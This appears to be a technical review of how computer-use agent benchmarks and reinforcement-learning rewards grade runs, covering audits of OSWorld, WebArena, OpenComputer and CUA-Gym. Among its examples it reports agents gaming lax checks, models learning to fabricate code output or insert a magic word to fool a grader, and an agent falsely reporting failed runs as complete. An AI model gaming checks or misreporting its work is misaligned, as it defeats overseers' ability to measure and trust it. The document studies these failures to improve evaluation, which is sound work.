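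El Hattami and colleagues report that the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent they evaluated. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave most of the false negatives in place, or a drop of 11 percentage points, which would be a much larger improvement. The figure doesn't include false positives.

The repaired benchmark's "hard" subset grew from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in the current release, so scores on the two aren't comparable. Even a correct task can be impossible to run. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data failed to download.

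### A second look at 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. The other 93 came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), whose expert review of 1,302 runs found that rule-based checks underreport success.

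GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150 runs, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. The labels recorded whether the agent had failed, the grader had rejected a success, the task was broken or the evidence was unclear, and gave a cause if the agent had failed. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and another 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided the label. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

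| Benchmark | What its grader reads | Runs | Agent failed | False negative | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | answer, address and page contents | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | the same, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
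| AssistantBench | answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In all five of WebArena's errors, the grader rejected correct work. One agent, for example, was failed even though it had listed the five posts among the top ten in the books forum that recommended a single book. AssistantBench's five errors came from broken tasks. It sends agents to the live web, where one agent got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. OSWorld had both kinds of error. One of its broken tasks involved the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

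The overall figure of 15.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The individual benchmarks have very small samples, so the same formula gives wider intervals of roughly 10% to 42% for WebArena and 0% to 14% for WorkArena. The difference between these two is probably not just luck. If five errors fell at random among their 47 runs, all five would land on WebArena only about 2% of the time. But 21.7% is too imprecise to quote as WebArena's error rate.

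Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't detect false positives. An agent that pasted the whole customer list would have passed, so its run would not have been in the sample. The 15.3% is also a share of failures, not of all runs. If 10.7% of failures are really successes, as in this sample, and all the passes are right, an agent that scored 30% should have scored about 37%, and one that scored 70% should have scored about 73%.

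The labels are partly a matter of judgement. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa between people and models was 0.19 to 0.32. These runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so lower agreement is expected. Still, reviewers differed in the share of verdicts they considered wrong, from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups.

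GPT-5.5 found 14 false negatives with screenshots and 8 without them, while Claude found 10 with screenshots and 6 without. Many grading errors are therefore hard to find when a benchmark publishes only its agents' actions and text.

### People regrade WebArena-Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, examined WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 on all of them in four settings, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. In every setting, a memory aid recorded what each action had changed and what was left to do. In two, the agent also received a written guide to the procedure where one was available.

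WebArena's original grader scored the runs first, and people then reviewed every failure. They changed a verdict only if the state of the website, the screenshots or the answer showed that the agent had done the task. The agent's own notes could help a reviewer find evidence but didn't count as proof. This rule was necessary because, in the best-scoring setting, the agent had reported seven failed runs as 100% complete.

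| GPT-5.5 setting | Original score | Score after review | Successes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 failures, or 10%, which is at the bottom of the range consistent with Dong and colleagues' sample for WebArena. The 47 aren't independent cases, since the same tasks appear in all four settings and a faulty check can fail all four runs.

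Some of the rejected answers had harmless extra text or listed items in a different order when the user hadn't asked for a particular order. In other runs, the agent made the right change but the final text check missed it. Other problems came from how runs ended. One agent worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, then issued several badly formatted final commands before exiting correctly. The system still recorded an execution error.

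These errors can distort comparisons as well as lower scores. Under the original grader, GPT-5.5 without the guide passed six fewer tasks when allowed ten more actions. After review, the difference is one task. At 15 actions, the original scores are the same with and without the guide, but after review the score with the guide is three tasks higher. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, warned against comparing the two action limits directly, and found no statistically significant effect of the guide. Even so, their results show that a grader can create or hide a difference between two agents by missing more successes in one setting than in another.

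Gan and colleagues also reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Therefore, neither audit shows how many of WebArena's recorded successes are wrong.

### What earlier runs leave behind

A check can also be wrong because WebArena's websites keep a previous agent's changes until someone resets them. To reset a site, a researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

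Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read information and so don't require a reset afterwards, but changes made in earlier runs can still affect these tasks. For example, WebArena has a fixed reference answer for "When was the last time I bought shampoo?" If an agent in an earlier run ordered shampoo, the next agent can read the order history correctly, report the new date and be marked wrong.

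Leftover changes can also give an agent undeserved credit, as with the calendar meeting that an earlier run had already moved. Another task asks the agent to delete all reviews by "the scammer Yoke". Once one agent has done this, a check that only tests whether Yoke's reviews are gone will pass every later agent.

After testing Surfer 2 on WebArena, Andreux and colleagues described the benchmark as highly stateful, with tasks that depend on one another, which makes results hard to reproduce. The sites were also hard to host, particularly the map, which needed manual repairs. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before their evaluation but still found at least one task in which a change may have carried over from the previous run. They kept that task in their totals and marked it in their records.

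WebArena Verified solves half of this problem by recording each run's requests separately, so an agent can't get credit for a deletion that another agent requested. But an agent that finds Yoke's reviews already gone has nothing to delete, so it sends no deletion request and fails a check that requires one. Only a clean starting state prevents both errors. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, therefore runs each task in isolation.

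### Why WorkArena did better

WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, equipment and other records. Its grader reads those records directly from the database. If the task is to create a support ticket with high urgency, the grader finds the new ticket and compares its urgency field with the required value. A grader that reads the web page would have to find the urgency on the page and allow for the different ways the site might display it, such as "High" or "1 - High". Reading the database is less likely to produce a mistake because each field has one location and one type of value.

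That advantage isn't available when the task is a question, because a correct run changes no records. Careful text matching can still work for these tasks. TimeWarp, another benchmark for web agents, normalises answers before comparing them, and its checks agreed with a learned judge 99.87% of the time. That is strong evidence that differences in format needn't cause many errors, though a correct answer rejected by both the check and the judge would still count as agreement. The JSON answers in WebArena Verified also limit differences in format, since an answer with separate "month" and "count" fields is much like a database row.

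But reading the final state is not enough by itself. OSWorld also does this, and it rejected correct work in 8 of 57 runs because its checks missed valid alternative solutions. The tasks may explain part of the difference. There is usually one correct record when an instruction gives the value of every field in a form, but a request to edit a document or change a setting often has several acceptable results. Dong and colleagues recommend that a check test exactly what the instruction states, and that designers try it on both correct and incorrect results before release.

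WorkArena's clean record is also limited to false negatives, because the audit covered only failed runs. A check that reads the right field of the right ticket could still pass a run in which the agent created a second ticket by mistake. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* looks for errors of this kind.

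## Office and desktop software: reading application state in OpenComputer

WorkArena's grader can read a ticket's urgency from one field of one database. Desktop programs don't share a database like this. A spreadsheet program saves its work as a file, a photo organiser keeps its tags in a private database, and a media player may hold its playback position only in memory. Developers built these programs for people looking at a screen, so anyone grading an agent's work in them must first find out where each program keeps its state and how to read it.

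### One script per task: OSWorld

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP, the mail client Thunderbird and the browser Chrome. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test system can restore from a snapshot. A setup script then adds the task's files and opens the right windows, because a separate snapshot for each task would take up gigabytes.

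When the agent stops, a "getter" function fetches the relevant part of the state, and an evaluator function compares it with the required result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches Chrome's cookie data and the evaluator checks that none belong to Amazon. Getters could not read some programs without preparation, so Xie and colleagues opened debugging ports in Chrome and the media player VLC, wrote extensions for the code editor VS Code, and used reverse-engineering tools to decrypt Thunderbird's account information. They created 134 evaluator functions. Writing and testing the check for one task took about two hours of work on average.

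In 2024 the best model solved 12.24% of the tasks, while computer science students solved 72.36%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, but the test has changed since 2024. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, mostly by changing the checks rather than the tasks. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them could reasonably be double-spaced or left alone, so the check had to allow both. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

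The same group's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks. It replaces the single pass-or-fail result with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Model judges award 11.53% of the total score, for outcomes that are hard to check with code.

Errors remained in OSWorld after the 2025 repairs. Dong and colleagues audited 57 failed runs from the repaired version and found that 17.5% of the verdicts were wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went through every task and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one, the user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires the pick-up and return times to be noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet that opens at 260%, but the check only tests that the zoom has decreased, so an agent could pass by shrinking the sheet to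 an unreadable 10%.

Annotators for *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed every run that the repaired scripts passed in that paper's experiment and found no false positives. This is compatible with Epoch AI's example, because a lax check produces a false positive only when an agent makes the mistake that the check allows, and an agent trying to help rarely zooms out to 10%. The annotators did find false negatives. In one run, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

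### Where OpenComputer finds the state

*OpenComputer*, which Wei and colleagues released in May 2026, covers 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. It is organised by application instead of by task. Each application has a verifier, a module of small functions called endpoints (17.7 on average) that the checks for any task can call. Query endpoints return a piece of state, such as the contents of a cell, and check endpoints compare a piece of state with an expected value. Both return results as JSON, so a program can combine them.

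The endpoints reach the state through several channels:

| Channel | What it is | What a check can read there |
|---|---|---|
| Saved files | the documents the user works on | cells, formulas, slides, musical notes |
| UNO | LibreOffice's interface for other programs | the contents of an open document |
| Browser debugging protocol | a connection meant for web developers | open tabs and page contents |
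| D-Bus | the system Linux programs use to exchange messages | whether a media player is playing |
| SQLite profiles | small databases in the user's folders | bookmarks, photo tags, library collections |

If an agent edits a spreadsheet without saving it, UNO returns the new value while the file still contains the old one. Whoever writes the check has to decide whether unsaved work counts. The instructions for OpenComputer's spreadsheet tasks include saving the workbook. OSWorld's grader can save a file itself before reading it, so an agent that didn't save its work could still pass.

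The pipeline first builds an application's verifier and tests it by having a real agent carry out small tasks. It then proposes benchmark tasks without consulting the verifier. Wei and colleagues consider this the most important rule of the process, because the tasks would otherwise drift towards whatever the verifier already supports. Finally, the pipeline matches each proposal to the verifier's endpoints. A finished task has 6.9 checks on average.

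Because the checks read only the final state, they can grade agents that work in different ways. On 343 tasks from 14 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time when it used the screen and mouse and 67.2% when it used commands and scripts. The scripted runs took less than a quarter of the time.

### Two words in one cell

In the spreadsheet task mentioned earlier, suppose the agent has to enter "alpha" in cell A1 and "beta" in cell B1, then save the file. It clicks on A1, types "alpha beta" and saves. In a narrow column, the text runs over into the empty cell beside it, so a screenshot shows the two words side by side, roughly where they should be. A simplified set of checks might return:

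```
{"check": "file exists", "pass": true}
{"check": "A1", "expected": "alpha", "actual": "alpha beta", "pass": false}
{"check": "B1", "expected": "beta", "actual": null, "pass": false}
```

The run fails, and the output shows why. A formula in another sheet that looks up B1 would find nothing there.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) state the general point mathematically in *StateAct*. Let s be the program's state, f(s) the screenshot it produces, and G(s) the correct verdict. If a judge sees only the screenshot, its verdict must be a function of f(s). If two states produce the same screenshot but only one is a success, no such function equals G, however accurately the judge reads the screenshot. For example, a cell can show the total 1,240 because it contains a formula or because someone typed the number. The two look identical until one of the figures above changes.

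As with the duplicate meeting, a judge with the whole trajectory may have seen more, such as the agent typing the number.

### Credit for part of a task

OpenComputer's reward is the fraction of checks that a run passes, and only a run that passes them all counts as a success. The agent in the spreadsheet example gets a third of the reward. The two measures can tell quite different stories about the same agents:

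| Agent | Success rate | Average reward | Average reward on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 5.7% | 27.8% | 23% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because every success has a reward of 1. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete nearly the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.4 gets much closer to success on the tasks it fails. Long tasks widen the gap between credit earned and tasks completed. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but finished 20.6% of the tasks.

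Partial credit can overstate an agent's progress if the checks are poorly chosen. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to arrange a short piano piece for a quartet in the music program MuseScore. Of the nine checks that Wei and colleagues give as examples, two are true before the agent starts, because the original file already exists and the piece already has four bars in 4/4 time. On these nine checks, an agent that did nothing would earn 22% of the reward. Such checks are useful for detecting damage, but they would be fairer as conditions that reduce the agent's score when they fail, like *Agent-Diff*'s rule against unrelated changes.

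The same nine checks require at least 52 notes in the score but don't test their pitch, although the instruction specifies every note for the viola and cello. Unless the full list includes a pitch test, an agent could write the wrong pitches and get full marks.

*OSWorld 2.0* reviewed its checkpoints for this kind of unearned credit. In one example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a check that reads only the stops along the way would also reward a driving route. Eight further checks test for serious side effects, such as damage to the user's documents or leaked passwords. The benchmark reports their results separately, so an agent can complete a task and cause harm that its task score doesn't reflect.

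### Using a model to debug the checks

OpenComputer's checks contained many errors at first. To find them, Wei and colleagues generated 450 simple tasks, had an agent attempt each one, and graded the runs with both the checks and a learned judge. The two sets of grades differed on at least one point in 159 runs. The check was wrong in 76 of these cases, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them, 47 on the first attempt and the rest within three attempts.

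In one example, from the photo program darktable, the agent had to import three photos, give them star ratings and tag them all "batch_processed". It did so, and the judge accepted all ten criteria, but the checks rejected the four about the tag. The verifier was searching for tag names in the database file library.db, while darktable kept them in data.db. The repair process changed the query and reran the checks on the same saved state, and all ten passed.

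The original query had failed with an error because the table it referenced didn't exist, and the verifier had treated that error as a finding that the tag was missing. Reporting errors separately from negative results would have exposed the fault without a second grader.

In the other 83 disagreements, the check was not at fault. Always changing the check to match the judge would therefore have altered more working checks than faulty ones. The process also can't detect a mistake that both graders make, because it covers only runs on which they disagree.

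Wei and colleagues compared the checks with human verdicts on 120 other runs, and agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after. The repairs carried over to these runs because tasks in the same application use the same endpoints. For instance, the darktable repair corrects every check that looks up a tag.

It is less clear what the process may change. In the darktable case, it could edit only the verifier and its documentation. According to the project's website, it can also edit the task. Editing the task may be the right way to fix an ambiguous instruction, but it could also replace a task the verifier can't grade with an easier one it can. Agreement would then rise without the verifier improving.

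### Does the check really beat the judge?

On the 120 runs, the repaired checks matched the human verdict 113 times and the learned judge matched it 95 times. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick out the important steps. It then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

The checks were wrong seven times and the judge 25 times. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, even if they never made a mistake on the same run, which is the assumption least favourable to the checks.

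The two graders were closer on individual criteria, where the checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Small error rates add up when a run has to meet every criterion. If a grader is right about each criterion 92.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of them right on only 57% of tasks with seven criteria. The judge did better than that on whole runs, partly because a mistake about one criterion doesn't change the overall result if the run fails on another.

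The choice of tasks favoured the checks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't fully check, but a sample of 120 from all 1,017 tasks would include only about two of these, too few to explain a gap of 18 runs. Earlier choices may have mattered more, because when a proposed task doesn't fit the verifier, the pipeline can adapt or discard the task instead of extending the verifier. The 17 may not include tasks that were changed or discarded at that stage.

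Most of the checks' final lead over the judge came from the repairs. Before them, the checks agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 runs, only seven more than the judge, and a lead that small could easily be luck. (The reported 85.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs.) The repairs relied on a model's verdicts to find the faults, which is reasonable because the model is needed only during development and every later run benefits. But the checks had been through a round of debugging, and the judge hadn't necessarily had the same attention. Some of that effort might have improved the judge too.

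The comparison also mixes two differences, because the checks were code that read files, while the judge was a model that looked at screenshots. A model with access to the files might do better, but other evidence suggests that access isn't enough. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, a judge that could query the service directly still accepted almost a third of the failed end states. Yang and colleagues had a model inspect the saved results of an agent's work without being told the correct values. It detected that a calendar contained only 8 of 14 events, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Most of those contained wrong values that it couldn't work out. An OpenComputer check has the expected value written into it, which is probably as important as being able to read the file.

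Checks written in code had similar accuracy in a separate test on office documents. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes checks for 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. They look for required phrases, for structure such as a working formula, and for damage to parts of the file that should have stayed the same. A human reviewer agreed with 122 of 128 verdicts (95%), and the six errors were three false positives and three false negatives.

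Jiang and colleagues also damaged 36 correct files in 180 ways, for example by breaking their structure or removing requested content. The checks detected 174 of the faults. This is a good way to look for false positives because it doesn't depend on an agent happening to make a mistake that the checks miss. But the result covers only the kinds of damage that the designers thought of.

### What the state doesn't show

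A file records some of a document's appearance, such as font sizes, colours and the coordinates of shapes, and code can test these values as long as it allows some variation. Some OSWorld tasks require a "purple" or "green" background, and XLANG Lab now accepts a range of shades.

How several things look together is harder to check. In draw.io, a diagram editor included in OpenComputer, a task may require an arrow from one box to another. The verifier can confirm that the boxes, their labels and a connector exist, but not always that the arrow visibly joins the right boxes. A connector may be attached to both boxes in the file but run behind a third, or be attached to neither but end so close to them that they look joined. Wei and colleagues kept the 17 tasks out of the benchmark because they would leave such criteria to a vision model.

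The saved file doesn't fully determine what the user sees either. When a computer lacks a document's fonts, the program substitutes others, and text can move or overflow. XLANG Lab had to install a full set of fonts for OSWorld's word-processing and presentation tasks because missing fonts had caused formatting problems.

State checks can therefore give two results nearly the same score when a person would clearly prefer one. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), two models each rebuilt an Android app called ConnectYou. Their versions scored 41.9 and 40.7 on the programmatic checks, but 61.3 and 45.2 on visual ones. The second model, which couldn't see images, had left out a warning icon and a large illustration. Neither appears in the accessibility tree, the text description of the screen that Android provides for tools such as screen readers.

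*StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) requires a result to pass both a state check and a vision model. Its ten applications include LibreOffice and the 3D program Blender. To test the combination, Peng and colleagues made 80 faulty screenshots that would all have passed the state check alone, because the values it reads were unchanged. The vision model rejected 77 of them. But the faults were blank screens and screens partly covered by stripes, which are much easier to see than a misplaced arrow. Peng and colleagues also used other models, not people, to establish the right answers. The test shows that a vision model can catch a badly broken display, but provides little evidence about whether it can judge a layout.

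The model judges in *OSWorld 2.0* are used for harder judgments, such as whether an edited image meets the user's requirements. The designers split these judgments into yes-or-no questions and let them count for at most half of the score on any task. They then compared four judges with human answers on three saved states from each of 20 tasks. Agreement ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, but the judges were generally less reliable on images than on text.

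## Reinforcement learning on state checks: CUA-Gym

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can use a state check to score each attempt, needs far more tasks than a benchmark does. OSWorld's designers spent about two hours on each of their 369 checks. Wang and colleagues used coding agents to write the 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym, which they released in May 2026. At two hours each, those tasks would have taken one person about 32 working years.

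Each training item is a triple (t, s, r) of an instruction, a reproducible starting state, and a reward program that reads the final state and returns a number from 0 to 1. The three must be consistent with each other. An item that asks the agent to rename a chart is useless if the starting spreadsheet has no chart or the reward program looks for it in the wrong file.

### One agent builds, another writes the reward

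The process starts from an instruction and a list of what the starting state must contain, such as certain files or messages. A builder agent writes two scripts and runs them on two virtual machines. One script creates the starting state, and the other creates the goal state that a successful run should leave.

A second agent writes the reward program. It can read the instruction and inspect both finished states, but it can't open the builder's scripts or working folder. An orchestrator sends the work back for revision, for up to five rounds, until these conditions hold:

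- both of the builder's scripts run without errors;
- the reward is exactly 1 in the goal state and exactly 0 in the starting state;
- the reward program contains none of six forbidden patterns, such as returning a fixed score or giving points merely because a file exists.

Wang and colleagues separated the two jobs because an agent that does both tends to check for its own way of reaching the goal. Suppose the task is to total a column and the builder's script writes the formula =SUM(B2:B9). If the same agent writes the check, it may look for that exact formula and fail a run that got the same total with a different one. An agent given only the task is more likely to check the total.

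The barrier hides the builder's method, but the reward writer can still see the result, including the formula, in the goal state. Both agents also read the same guide to each application, so an error in the guide can mislead both. The evidence that the barrier works is indirect. Wang and colleagues point out that training didn't suffer the collapses that exploitable rewards often cause, but their main experiments don't include a version without the barrier.

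Requiring a reward of 0 in the starting state prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing, as one did on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It also excludes any task in which the agent should change nothing, because the start and goal states are identical and the reward can't be both 0 and 1. Agents may need such tasks. When Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) left impossible tasks out of the training set for *ZeroGUI*, a system that trains agents on rewards from a learned judge, success on the impossible test tasks fell from 41% to 22%.

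Testing the reward on two states also gives little evidence about whether it is correct on other states. The loose calendar check that accepts a duplicate of Ana's meeting would meet the conditions, because it returns 0 at the start and 1 at the goal.

Two filters check for such faults. The first has several language models vote on each item, and it removed about 3,100 items. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times, and a learned judge grades the final screenshots. If the average reward differs too much from the judge's average grade, the item goes back for repair. This filter removed another 1,278 items, mostly because Claude never solved them or solved them too easily. Together the filters rejected about 12% of the items that reached them.

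The second filter can find a loose check only if Claude makes the mistake that the check allows. It also compares averages, so a false positive on one attempt and a false negative on another can cancel out. The number of rejected items doesn't show how often the remaining rewards are wrong.

### The applications

The tasks run in 110 environments. Sixteen are desktop programs for office work, browsing, image editing, software development and media. The other 94 are imitations of web applications such as Gmail, Jira and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues chose them using a US government classification of occupations and Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work.

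Coding agents also built the web applications. One researched the real product and wrote a specification, a second wrote the code, and a third clicked on every interactive element and reported any differences from the specification. The median application has about 5,700 lines of code, 14 page types and five kinds of record.

Every application has the same interface for controlling its state. A setup script can inject a starting state, so the same mail application can start with an empty inbox in one task and a month's backlog in another. A reward program can request the starting state, the current state and the diff between them. The diff leaves out fields that change only because someone viewed a page. A reset restores the default data. A session number in each request keeps parallel runs separate.

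The imitations have no logins, network delays, rate limits or rare server failures, so an agent can't learn from them how to recover when, for example, a save times out.

### Training on groups of attempts

CUA-Gym's training method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), has the agent attempt each task several times from the same starting state. It then compares each attempt's reward with the others in the group. The advantage of attempt i is

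Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method also limits how far a single update can move the model. GSPO is a variant of the better-known Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage in the same way.

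If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. So a task is useful only while the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, or earns different amounts of partial credit on different attempts.

Wang and colleagues first had two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained the models on 10,858 of the tasks.

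| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After training, the smaller model matched the untrained larger one. Its gain seems to come from the reinforcement learning, since it scored only about 53% after imitating Claude.

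The WebArena gains are smaller, and the larger model's two-point gain could easily be luck. If the test used all 812 tasks, two points is about 16 tasks. The largest training runs used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The bigger improvement on OSWorld makes sense because the training items follow OSWorld's format and include some of the same desktop programs.

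Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. Scores were highest with the largest set and showed no sign of levelling off.

The evidence for adding environments is weaker. Training a separate agent by reinforcement learning for each set of environments would have cost too much, so Wang and colleagues had models imitate Claude's successful runs instead. With 3,000 runs, going from 10 environments to 80 improved results modestly. Doubling the runs to 6,000 across the 80 environments improved them much more. The researchers conclude that more runs can't replace variety, but they didn't test 6,000 runs in 10 environments, so they lack the comparison needed to support this.

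The Qwen team and XLANG Lab built on this design in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), with about 40,000 checkable tasks. Their model reached 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified in August. Reinforcement learning was only one of several ingredients, alongside a larger collection of human demonstrations. In the final round of training, reinforcement learning raised the score on separate validation tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%.

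### When the reward is wrong

Suppose an agent fails a task eight times, and the check wrongly gives one of the failures a reward of 1. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. The wrongly rewarded attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. With correct grading, all eight advantages would be zero, so anything the agent learns from this group comes from the grading error.

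Wrongly giving partial credit would have the same effect. If the check had given that attempt 0.1 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so the advantages would be the same.

A false negative on a hard task does less damage. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds and the check misses it, all the rewards are zero, so the agent doesn't learn from the success but doesn't learn anything wrong either. On an easy task, if seven attempts pass and the check wrongly fails the eighth, training discourages that correct attempt with an advantage of −2.65, but it also reinforces the seven other correct attempts.

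Even a fairly accurate check produces many false positives on hard tasks, because there are many failures to misjudge. If the check wrongly passes 5% of failures and its errors are independent, about a third of groups of eight failures will contain at least one false reward.

The average effect is easy to derive for pass-or-fail rewards. Let p be the agent's true success rate, and let FPR and FNR be the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates. Successful attempts earn a reward with probability 1 − FNR, and failed ones with probability FPR. The expected measured reward is therefore

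q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + p(1 − FPR − FNR)

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader that ignores the agent's work has J = 0. If J is negative, failures earn more than successes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to work out how errors affect training. On average, a successful attempt earns J more than a failed one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the measured rewards gives the gap between their average advantages:

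gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

In Ning and colleagues' experiment on service APIs, the model-written programs rejected more correct work than the learned judge but accepted far fewer failures. The two graders still look similar by J, which is 0.74 for the programs and 0.67 for the judge.

| Grader | True success rate | Measured reward | Share of rewards that go to failures | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
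| Programs | 10% | 11% | 29% | 2.4 |
| Judge | 10% | 38% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Programs | 50% | 41% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Judge | 50% | 65% | 24% | 1.4 |

A low false-positive rate matters most early in training on hard tasks, when the agent rarely succeeds. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, three quarters of the judge's rewards go to failed attempts, and its signal is much weaker than the programs'. The two graders give almost the same signal when the agent succeeds half the time.

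Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that an agent improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Errors with a positive J should slow training without changing where it ends. They tested this by randomly flipping the test results of a small model learning to write Python. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy, and each figure below is an average of five runs:

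| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula above may explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap in advantage is about 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when they are all false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports that false positives did more harm, on a different set of tests. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the score of a model trained with GRPO by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for false negatives.

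### Errors that an agent can learn

A state check gives the same result every time it reads the same state, so its errors aren't random. If an agent finds a state that the check wrongly accepts, it can earn the reward again by returning to that state.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random grading errors with predictable ones by training models on sums of decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a grader that rejected correct answers in one common format, because the model learned to use a different format. Other graders accepted every answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still mostly showed its working, and stopped improving at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared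 with 86% under a correct grader.

The grader's initial error rate didn't predict this, because the model rarely wrote "python" before training. An audit of a state check has the same weakness. OSWorld's lax zoom check looks harmless while agents rarely zoom out too far, but it would still reward that behaviour if training made it more common.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Real false positives aren't always harmful. In one experiment they cite, programming tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. Errors confined to particular tasks may do little damage if the agent can't learn a general trick from them.

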